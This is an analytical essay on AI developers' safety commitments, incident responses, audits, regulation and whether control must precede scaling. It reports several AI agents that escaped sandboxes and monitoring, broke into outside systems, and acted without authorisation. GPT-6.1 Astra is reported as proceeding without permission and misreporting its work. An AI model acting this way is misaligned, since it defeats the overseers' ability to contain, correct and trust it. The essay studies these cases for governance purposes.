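The old promise already had an exception. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, would make the final decision.

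Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the change by saying that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a model that crossed a threshold could force a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

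On this evidence, Anthropic withdrew a promise rather than breaking it. Gallagher doesn't allege that any model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. Anthropic also published its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with unexplained changes by xAI and Google DeepMind. Still, a pledge to pause is meant to hold when pausing becomes difficult, and Karnofsky's account suggests that Anthropic dropped its pledge because that point was getting closer.

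The pledge had no legal force even while it lasted. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. That document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anyone checking a company's promise therefore needs to know which of its documents the law applies to.

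Anthropic has paused some work since dropping the pledge. After its models broke into real organisations' systems, it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, it said in August, suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

### OpenAI's models at the High and Critical levels

OpenAI's models did reach the company's thresholds. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the required standard.

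OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods, a capability it had no robust way to evaluate. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

Even if OpenAI did mean this, the rule was seriously flawed, because no test result can reliably trigger safeguards that depend on a capability nobody can reliably measure.

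On 7 August, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra might reach the higher threshold, Critical, in cybersecurity and that it was pausing internal work on the model until it met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, and it began releasing the model two days later.

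In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it did not stop all work on Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in mid-August some Astra training and evaluations met the new standards, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. OpenAI could answer that it had only said Astra might be Critical, and that the safeguards were in place by the time it was sure.

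OpenAI did pause, and it says the pauses were costly. But outsiders can't establish whether it kept its promise exactly, because OpenAI decided both when Astra counted as Critical and when the safeguards were good enough.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. OpenAI described its new safeguards as tougher, and they may well be. Anyone judging its handling of Astra should still use the version of the framework that applied at the time.

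Another of OpenAI's August rules was soon tested. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

On 20 September a research model in training got past the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the alert came after 15 minutes, but the run ended about two and a half hours later. So the alert was on time, but the pause seems to have been about two hours late. The delay might be innocent, for example if staff at first thought the alert was false.

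OpenAI then stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents could not "trivially exploit" any of the routes to the internet while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

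As of 18 November, OpenAI's policy was to train its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before staff can use it for practical work, and another before release. OpenAI has also built a control that stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each project doesn't have to build its own. This removes one cause of delay, but most of the two and a half hours in September probably went on something other than delivering the order.

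The company's account of who makes these decisions is less reassuring. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review them, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The post also presents safety cases as a new process, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI had called them "an aspirational north star" in September. The guidelines OpenAI published then covered only reinforcement learning. An outsider would need to know what a safety case must prove, and whether training stops if it fails to.

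### The release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone ahead with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

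According to Mint, Jain also said that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to reduce its effort when a task gets difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but some obstacles are deliberate limits on what it may do.

OpenAI withheld a planned product just before its annual developer conference because an agent didn't stay within its limits, which is the kind of behaviour that matters most for control. This is the best evidence that the company will give up something valuable over such behaviour.

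This is weak evidence that OpenAI keeps its red lines, because a model could ignore its instructions and still stay below every threshold OpenAI had published. OpenAI also wrote the tests, ran them, set the pass mark and made the decision.

It had also released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which the UK's AI Security Institute found more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The bar presumably lies between the two Astra models, but outsiders can't tell where.

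This will matter when OpenAI releases a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra. Suppose Astra exceeded its authorisation in 6% of test runs and the new model does so in 3%. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had halved the failure rate, but customers wouldn't know whether the new model meets the standard that Astra failed. Customers could check if OpenAI published the failure rates and the pass mark for both models.

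### What outsiders can check and enforce

Outside evaluators can see things that a company leaves out of its reports. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review and published their findings on 22 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

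Evaluators who work inside a company for months could go back and check whether it kept its red lines. In September Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. They would be most useful for finding out who ran a test, what the result was and what the company did next. Their value depends on what they can see and whether they can publish it without the company's approval. When OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the Hugging Face attack, for example, it limited them to one week. An evaluator who finds a breach may also have no power to stop the work.

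Auditors could check more routinely whether a company follows its own procedures. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Three of the six, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, had scored 0% on internal audit in the SaferAI study. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Anthropic's earlier commitment to an outside review roughly once a year covered only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

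An audit is also only as good as the rules that the auditor checks. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework because the company designed that document to be easy to comply with. She would prefer something like financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a government regulator oversees the board. She cites Dean Ball, who argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so not prescribing them may be a strength of California's law. Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but she doesn't want the companies to write them either.

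California's SB 53 legally requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, though it remains unclear what counts as one. According to Gallagher, the law has no mechanism for independent verification, and a company can weaken its framework when it becomes inconvenient. The fine is also tiny relative to a large developer's revenue. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion, and it has since grown far beyond that. Even at $20 billion a year, the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. New York's RAISE Act likewise requires companies to publish a framework and follow it. The Future of Life Institute lists a third state law, Illinois's SB 315, among those in force or due to take effect.

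The EU has more power over what companies promise and what happens if they break those promises. Companies that sign its code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for one violation in California.

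### Whether a flexible promise is worth having

Karnofsky makes the best case for flexible promises. If crossing a threshold means a ruinous pause, the people who run the tests have a reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. A company with a softer promise can report its results more honestly. It can also correct a badly chosen threshold, and it doesn't have to pretend it would stop while its competitors carried on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards.

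Critics reply that a promise with so many ways out doesn't bind anybody. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors in billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. And if companies' promises allow them to lower their safeguards to match competitors, one company's decision to lower its own can lead all the others to follow.

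The events of 2026 give the flexible view some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work after their incidents, although both had weakened their pledges to do so, and OpenAI withheld a model that it had not publicly promised to withhold. But these pauses lasted only days or weeks, and the companies had obvious security problems to fix. They are little evidence of whether either company would stop for a year because it couldn't make a profitable model safe, which is what the original pledges were for.

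Karnofsky's argument also depends on who does the testing. The pressure he describes arises because the company that would lose money from a bad result also decides whether the result is bad. Having outsiders run and judge the test would relieve much of that pressure while keeping the consequence of a bad result. It would not relieve competitive pressure, because a company that pauses alone still falls behind its rivals, however honest the test. That is a good reason for binding rules on every company and a fair excuse for a company that won't promise to pause alone, but it doesn't excuse vague thresholds, unpublished pass marks or unexplained changes, because a company can compete without them.

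A company that wants to stay free to change its policy could still commit to a binding process for changing it. It could promise, for example, to announce any weakening of the policy 90 days before it takes effect. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge, but customers and regulators would have had three months to respond.

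## Deciding whether control must be shown before scaling

Giving customers ninety days' notice before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause would not have settled whether it should pause. On 30 November 2026, the heads of three AI developers took different positions on whether companies may build more capable systems before they can control them. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI said that companies should not build what they can't align, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejected a general halt but called for slower progress. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

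### Before which step?

A developer makes a system more capable, or gives it more to do, in several steps. Each step has different risks, so the developer should have different evidence before taking it.

| Step | What can go wrong | What the developer could show first |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text | Someone steals the weights, or the model is more capable than anyone prepared for | Secure computers, and a tested plan for the later steps |
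| Reinforcement learning with live tools | The model acts on real systems while its behaviour is still changing | That the training environment holds, and that staff can end a run within minutes |
| Internal use | Agents misuse the company's own code, passwords and computers | That stop orders reach every copy |
| Public release | Strangers misuse the model, and many more copies run | Low failure rates in realistic tests, and a way to withdraw the model |
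| Automated AI research | Faults carry over into the next model, and progress outruns review | That people can still check the work and reject it |

A model takes no actions during pretraining, so there is little point in asking for proof that it obeys stop orders. Asking for working stop controls makes a lot of sense before reinforcement learning with live tools, because the agent acts from the first day of that training.

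A check at public release would come too late for much of this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, and the agent that reached a public chatbot in September was still in training. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei wants companies to assess risks before each training run and before internal use, as well as before commercial release.

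He also wants a delay before a new model helps to build its successors. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. He has asked Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If a developer produces a new frontier model every 120 days and needs each one to help build the next, a 14-day wait would make the cycle about 12% longer, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would make it 50% to 75% longer. The real effect would be smaller because the previous model can keep helping during the wait.

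### The case for control first

The argument that developers must show control before going further has three premises.

1. Some of the harm that a badly controlled system could do is irreversible.
2. Developers may be unable to add control once a system is capable enough.
3. Tests on weaker systems may not predict how stronger ones behave.

If all three are true, a developer can't safely build first and fix problems as they appear.

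The first premise is plainly true of small harms. Hugging Face, for example, can't take back its copied data. People disagree about whether AI systems could do irreversible harm on the scale of a permanent loss of control, which nobody has yet seen. Paul Christiano, a researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself here, thinks they could. The summary of his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) compares the Hugging Face attack to an attempted takeover. The attack followed almost the same course, but the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and didn't aim to take over completely. These differences are big, so the attack is good evidence of what agents can do but much weaker evidence that they would try to take control.

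So far, developers have been able to add control after scaling. In July, OpenAI took ten days to shut down the last known version of one model family, and by November it could stop a workload's output within 35 seconds. The second premise concerns systems that could hide from their monitors, keep copies elsewhere, or support so many businesses that nobody dares to switch them off. Training may not reliably fix a system that disobeys stop orders, either. Christiano points out that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If the same happened with stop orders, a developer that found the fault late might train its agents to hide their disobedience.

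There is more evidence for the third premise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith emphasises that good behaviour has to carry over from situations where an AI system can't do serious damage to situations where it can, and that there may be no room for mistakes in that step. *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) outlines how he thinks this problem could be solved. Monitoring methods may not carry over either. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman expects that reading models' written reasoning may become less effective as they do more computation without writing it down. Controls outside the model depend less on how it thinks, but OpenAI's agents have escaped from hardened virtual machines, so stronger models can defeat these controls too.

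The third premise also creates a problem for the argument. If tests on weaker systems predicted nothing about stronger ones, nobody could show control of a stronger system before building it, and "show control first" would mean "never build it". If the tests predict the behavior of slightly stronger systems, a developer can take small steps and check after each one. To measure how far the results carry over, a developer could publish a forecast of a model's failure-to-yield rate before training it, based on earlier models, and then compare the forecast with the result.

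### Whether control is possible at all

Roman Yampolskiy accepts that advanced AI may be something people should never build. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he notes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before putting resources into it. Nobody has done this for the control of advanced AI, so he places the burden of proof on those who believe control is possible. He also collects arguments from several fields that full control is impossible.

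Suppose a system has to obey every order literally, and somebody orders it to disobey. This creates a paradox, because the system disobeys whether or not it follows the order.

Another argument is that there is a trade-off between safety and control. In Yampolskiy's example, a passenger orders a self-driving car to stop on a motorway. Under explicit control, the car obeys. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger wherever it judges best. With each step, the car becomes less vulnerable to foolish orders, but the passenger has less control.

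Arguments for impossibility often draw on Rice's theorem (1953). It shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever pay a supplier more than $10,000.

These arguments rule out less than they seem to. The paradox shows that no system can obey every conceivable order, but a company needs its agents to obey only some orders, such as "stop". The car example shows that people may not want complete control, but they could still have enough. Rice's theorem concerns all possible programs, whereas a developer needs a proof about only one and can design that program to make the proof easy. For example, a developer could prove that a payment tool's running total enforces the $10,000 limit. If the agent has no other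 way to pay, the proof would cover every request it could make, and nobody would need to understand the model. Nobody knows how to write a similar check for "never deceives the manager", so Yampolskiy's doubts are more convincing there.

His argument about who should bear the burden of proof is stronger. Developers profit from their systems and have most of the information about them, so it is reasonable to expect them to supply the evidence. Drug companies have the same burden, but regulators require clinical trials from them rather than mathematical proof.

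### Prohibition, consensus and containment

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, reach a conclusion close to Yampolskiy's without relying on the claim that control is impossible. In *The Problem*, they argue that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. Better methods could change their forecast, so they argue for stopping now rather than for never building superintelligence.

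The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Consensus is a lower standard than proof, and the prohibition wouldn't apply to ordinary agents. The public could also reject a system that scientists consider controllable. But the statement doesn't specify who decides when there is a consensus, and scientists who believe that control can be tested only on real systems might never agree before one is built.

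According to TechRadar's *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem*, Suleyman has long wanted containment, meaning strict boundaries around what AI can do, before anyone relies on it to behave as intended. This order helps because testers can check a boundary without knowing what a model is trying to do. If a model behaves well in tests but differently later, a boundary that holds limits the damage. Microsoft's draft code adds rules about the model's own behaviour.

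His recent statements go further. On 25 November he warned on X that the industry was crossing a threshold and had to put safety and alignment first, according to Sina's *微软AI负责人警告：我们正跨越危险门槛，安全和对齐是当前最重要任务* (2026). Five days later he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", and that companies should then stop entirely. Business Today's *‘Stop AI development if…’* also quotes him as saying that if consciousness began to emerge in training, everyone should stop until developers could design it out.

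His rule then makes both containment and alignment conditions for going ahead, which is stricter than requiring either alone. But a company finds out whether it can align a model largely by training it. To be usable, the rule would have to name a test and the development step that depends on passing it. For example, it could say that a model that fails its stop tests gets no further reinforcement learning and no successor. Otherwise, a company could accept the whole rule and keep building because it expects to solve alignment later.

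### Reasons to go ahead

Perhaps the most natural objection is that people can study control only on systems that exist. OpenAI emphasised the empirical study of safety and alignment in a November 2025 post, according to Rediff (2025). The incidents of 2026 support the objection to some extent, since few people would have thought to test whether agents turn a code repository into a message board. But the objection is mainly a reason to study today's systems, which already exceed their limits and continue after being told to stop. It is stronger for problems that appear only in more capable models, such as reasoning that people can no longer read.

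More capable models could also help make AI safer. Amodei expects them to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Current models already provide some help. Business Today reports that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive and had the engineers use AI models to secure its systems. OpenAI also used agents to find escape routes from its training environments.

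AI models are well suited to security work because it is easy to check whether an attack works. They have been less useful on tasks where success is a matter of judgement, as METR found when it asked them to design evaluations.

AI also speeds up capability research, which makes control harder. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago, and attributes much of the speedup to AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, developers who build a stronger model to catch up on safety would fall further behind.

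The companies' main objection is that if one developer stops, a less careful competitor may take the lead. WPXI reports that, according to Amodei, only a few months usually separate the leading US developers, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six months to a year. A six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of a lead of that length. Amodei rejects a halt mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

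The objection that rivals would keep scaling is serious against a company pausing alone, but weak against a rule that binds everyone. Each company that makes this objection is also a rival that the others cite. Amodei concedes that Anthropic's strategy has this problem, because being ahead gives the company more influence over safety practices but also accelerates the field.

Many engineers would rightly reject the demand for proof, because nobody proves that an aircraft can't crash. Aviation regulators instead require failures that would destroy an aircraft to be extremely improbable, usually fewer than one per billion flight hours. TechRadar notes that people can check a mathematical proof, but no proof guarantees that an AI agent will respect every restriction. Developers don't yet have the evidence to show that AI agents meet a standard like aviation's. Aviation's figures come from decades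 of experience with parts that behave the same way when inspected, whereas an AI agent may behave differently when tested.

Finally, the danger may be overstated. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes the view that AI is a "normal technology", like the printing press or the internet, so society has time to adapt and conventional policies should work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because organisations change slowly. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who can build AI. OpenAI thought most systems roughly as capable as those of late 2025 should face minimal new regulation, but it did not take this view of superintelligence.

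People who hold this view can point out that ordinary measures ended every incident of 2026, and that catastrophic forecasts concern systems nobody has seen. But slow adoption by customers does little to slow a developer that uses agents in its own research, and most of the known incidents happened during developers' own training and testing.

### Slower progress instead of a halt

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fall between these positions because both call for a slower pace rather than a halt. The essay proposes three steps. Companies would bring in evaluators and give them the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek agreement on safety with China while keeping its export controls.

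In November, Amodei added five principles for a US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Pacing would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as WPXI quotes him. This rule puts control before scaling, but it applies one threshold at a time and requires better safeguards, not proof of control.

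Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted this. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance, and the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continue. Amodei promises to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January, but outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether he should be satisfied.

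Christiano would probably slow down now for a different reason. He thinks developers and governments can't yet slow down reliably, and that they need time to build the security, governance and risk management that would let them do so when it matters most.

OpenAI's November statement has two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and that these limits can rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The second principle is more definite than OpenAI's *Our principles*, in which the company expected periods when it would need to work with governments and others to make sure it had "sufficiently solved" serious problems before proceeding.

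Altman and Brockman also differ from Suleyman on whether alignment is enough. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes them as writing that AI vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", even if it were perfectly aligned. People who could not follow such an AI's plans could do little but agree to them.

To measure progress towards each threshold, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to each of the *N* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

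exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4, so lower is better. Models actually predict fragments of words, so a comparison between companies' models has to correct for how each model divides up text.

Perplexity is easy to measure and changes gradually, so it is a plausible basis for limiting pretraining. It is less suitable for the later steps, because reinforcement learning can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text. It also doesn't reflect how many copies of a model a company runs or what those copies are allowed to do. Perplexity is also hard to use for comparing models with people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models beat people at predicting the next word, yet those models were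 far less capable than people at most tasks.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the statement leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would follow a breach. The statement does link that limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin also mentions a July call for restraint from 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other developers.

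Anyone checking such limits would need to know how capable the models are. Suleyman acknowledged this in September, telling Fortune that coordination would mean disclosing models' capabilities to third parties (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*).

### What a safety case for training must contain

A developer that has to show its safeguards are sufficient could do so with a safety case. OpenAI has proposed safety cases that would set out why it is safe for frontier training to continue. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer can make in one: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, the controls would stop it from causing one, it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. The argument from inability gets weaker during a training run, because training is meant to make the model more capable.

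A usable case for a training run would need at least the following.

1. The activity it covers, such as one run with a stated amount of computation and a stated set of tools.
2. The outcomes it is meant to prevent, and how probable each may be.
3. An argument that connects the safeguards to those outcomes.
4. The evidence for each part of the argument, including tests that went badly.
5. The assumptions, and what staff would observe if one were false.
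6. The person who can reject the case, and what happens to the run if it fails halfway through.

For example, a developer might claim that an agent will stay outside the training environment for more than 30 minutes in fewer than one run in 100. Suppose agents escape in one run in 50, the monitors miss one escape in ten, and staff respond too late to one alert in five. The chance that an escape lasts more than 30 minutes is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Since agents escape in one run in 50, this would happen in about one run in 180, which is within the claimed limit.

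But this assumes that an agent able to escape is no better than others at avoiding the monitors. If every agent that escaped could also avoid the monitors, perhaps by using a flaw like the one that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI, the figure would be one run in 50 and the claim would fail. The reviewer should therefore ask which safeguards the same agent, or the same mistake, could defeat together.

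A safety case also has to expire, because the model at the end of a run is more capable than the one tested earlier. Staff would need to repeat the main tests at set points and stop the run if the results no longer supported the case. They would also have to check the case's assumptions against what happens in practice. On 20 September, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to end a run, so any safety case that relied on a 30-minute response would have failed.

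OpenAI acknowledges in its November statement that interpreting shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", according to Mint, so it matters who reviews a safety case. If the people who want the run to continue also judge the evidence, they could use the safety case to justify a decision they have already made.

### An illustrative decision

Suppose a developer can train its next model now or wait six weeks. Waiting causes a loss of 1 unit, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and waiting reduces the probability of a catastrophe by *d*. On average, waiting prevents a loss of 1,000*d*, so it is better to wait if *d* is more than 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points.

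Now suppose that, with probability 0.9, rivals would cause the same risk anyway. Waiting then helps only in the remaining tenth of cases. It saves 100*d* on average, so the break-even rises to 1 percentage point. In general, waiting pays if

*d* > *c* / (*L*(1 − *r*))

where *c* is the cost of waiting, *L* is the cost of a catastrophe, and *r* is the probability that rivals would cause the same risk anyway.

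| Cost of waiting | Cost of a catastrophe | Probability that rivals cause the same risk | Risk reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 1 point |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 10 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 10 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.9 | 0.01 points |

The two sides disagree about every input. Somebody who puts the total risk at 0.05% would not wait even without rivals, because no delay can reduce that risk by 0.1 percentage points. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. A reduction of 1 percentage point would remove only a fiftieth of that risk. Bensinger and colleagues would also make *L* much larger, since they expect extinction.

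Waiting means losing whatever good the model would have done in those weeks, as well as revenue. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, an older statement, gave the prospect of a much better world as one of its two reasons for building the technology despite the risks. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay in this race. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced it, so investors don't seem to have minded. But the shares were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little.

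Agreements and laws can change *r*, though supporters of a lone pause and supporters of carrying on both tend to treat it as fixed. If a law that bound every US developer lowered *r* from 0.9 to 0.5, the break-even would fall from 1 point to 0.2 points. This is the best argument for the pacing proposals, because a delay that makes no sense for one company could make sense for all of them together.

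The formula leaves out the possibility that waiting increases total risk. Suppose waiting cuts the developer's own risk by 1 point but, because of the rivals, cuts total risk by only 0.1 points. If a less careful rival then takes the lead and adds 0.5 points of new risk, total risk rises by 0.4 points. Whether this is realistic depends on how much less careful the rival is, which people at the leading company are poorly placed to judge.

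*d* has the least evidence behind it of all the inputs, and it depends on how the developer uses the six weeks. Fixing known flaws and rerunning failed tests could reduce the risk a lot, while merely waiting would reduce it very little. The developer should write down beforehand how it will use the time and which results would let it proceed. It can repeat the calculation when the six weeks are over. If the obvious flaws are gone and another delay would reduce the risk by less than the break-even amount, it can proceed without having proved that the model is safe.

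The answer also depends on the development step. Keeping live internet access out of reinforcement learning is a relatively small sacrifice, since OpenAI already does it for its most advanced models. It directly reduces the chance of another break-in, and a rival's agents would be unlikely to break into the same company instead. So a developer should show control before giving agents that access, even if it thinks the catastrophic forecasts are exaggerated. The case for delaying pretraining alone is less clear, because the model can't act yet and rivals may soon train a similar one. A common rule may help most with automated AI research. Waiting could matter a lot there because people would otherwise have less time to check each new model, but a developer that waits alone gives up speed that its rivals gain.
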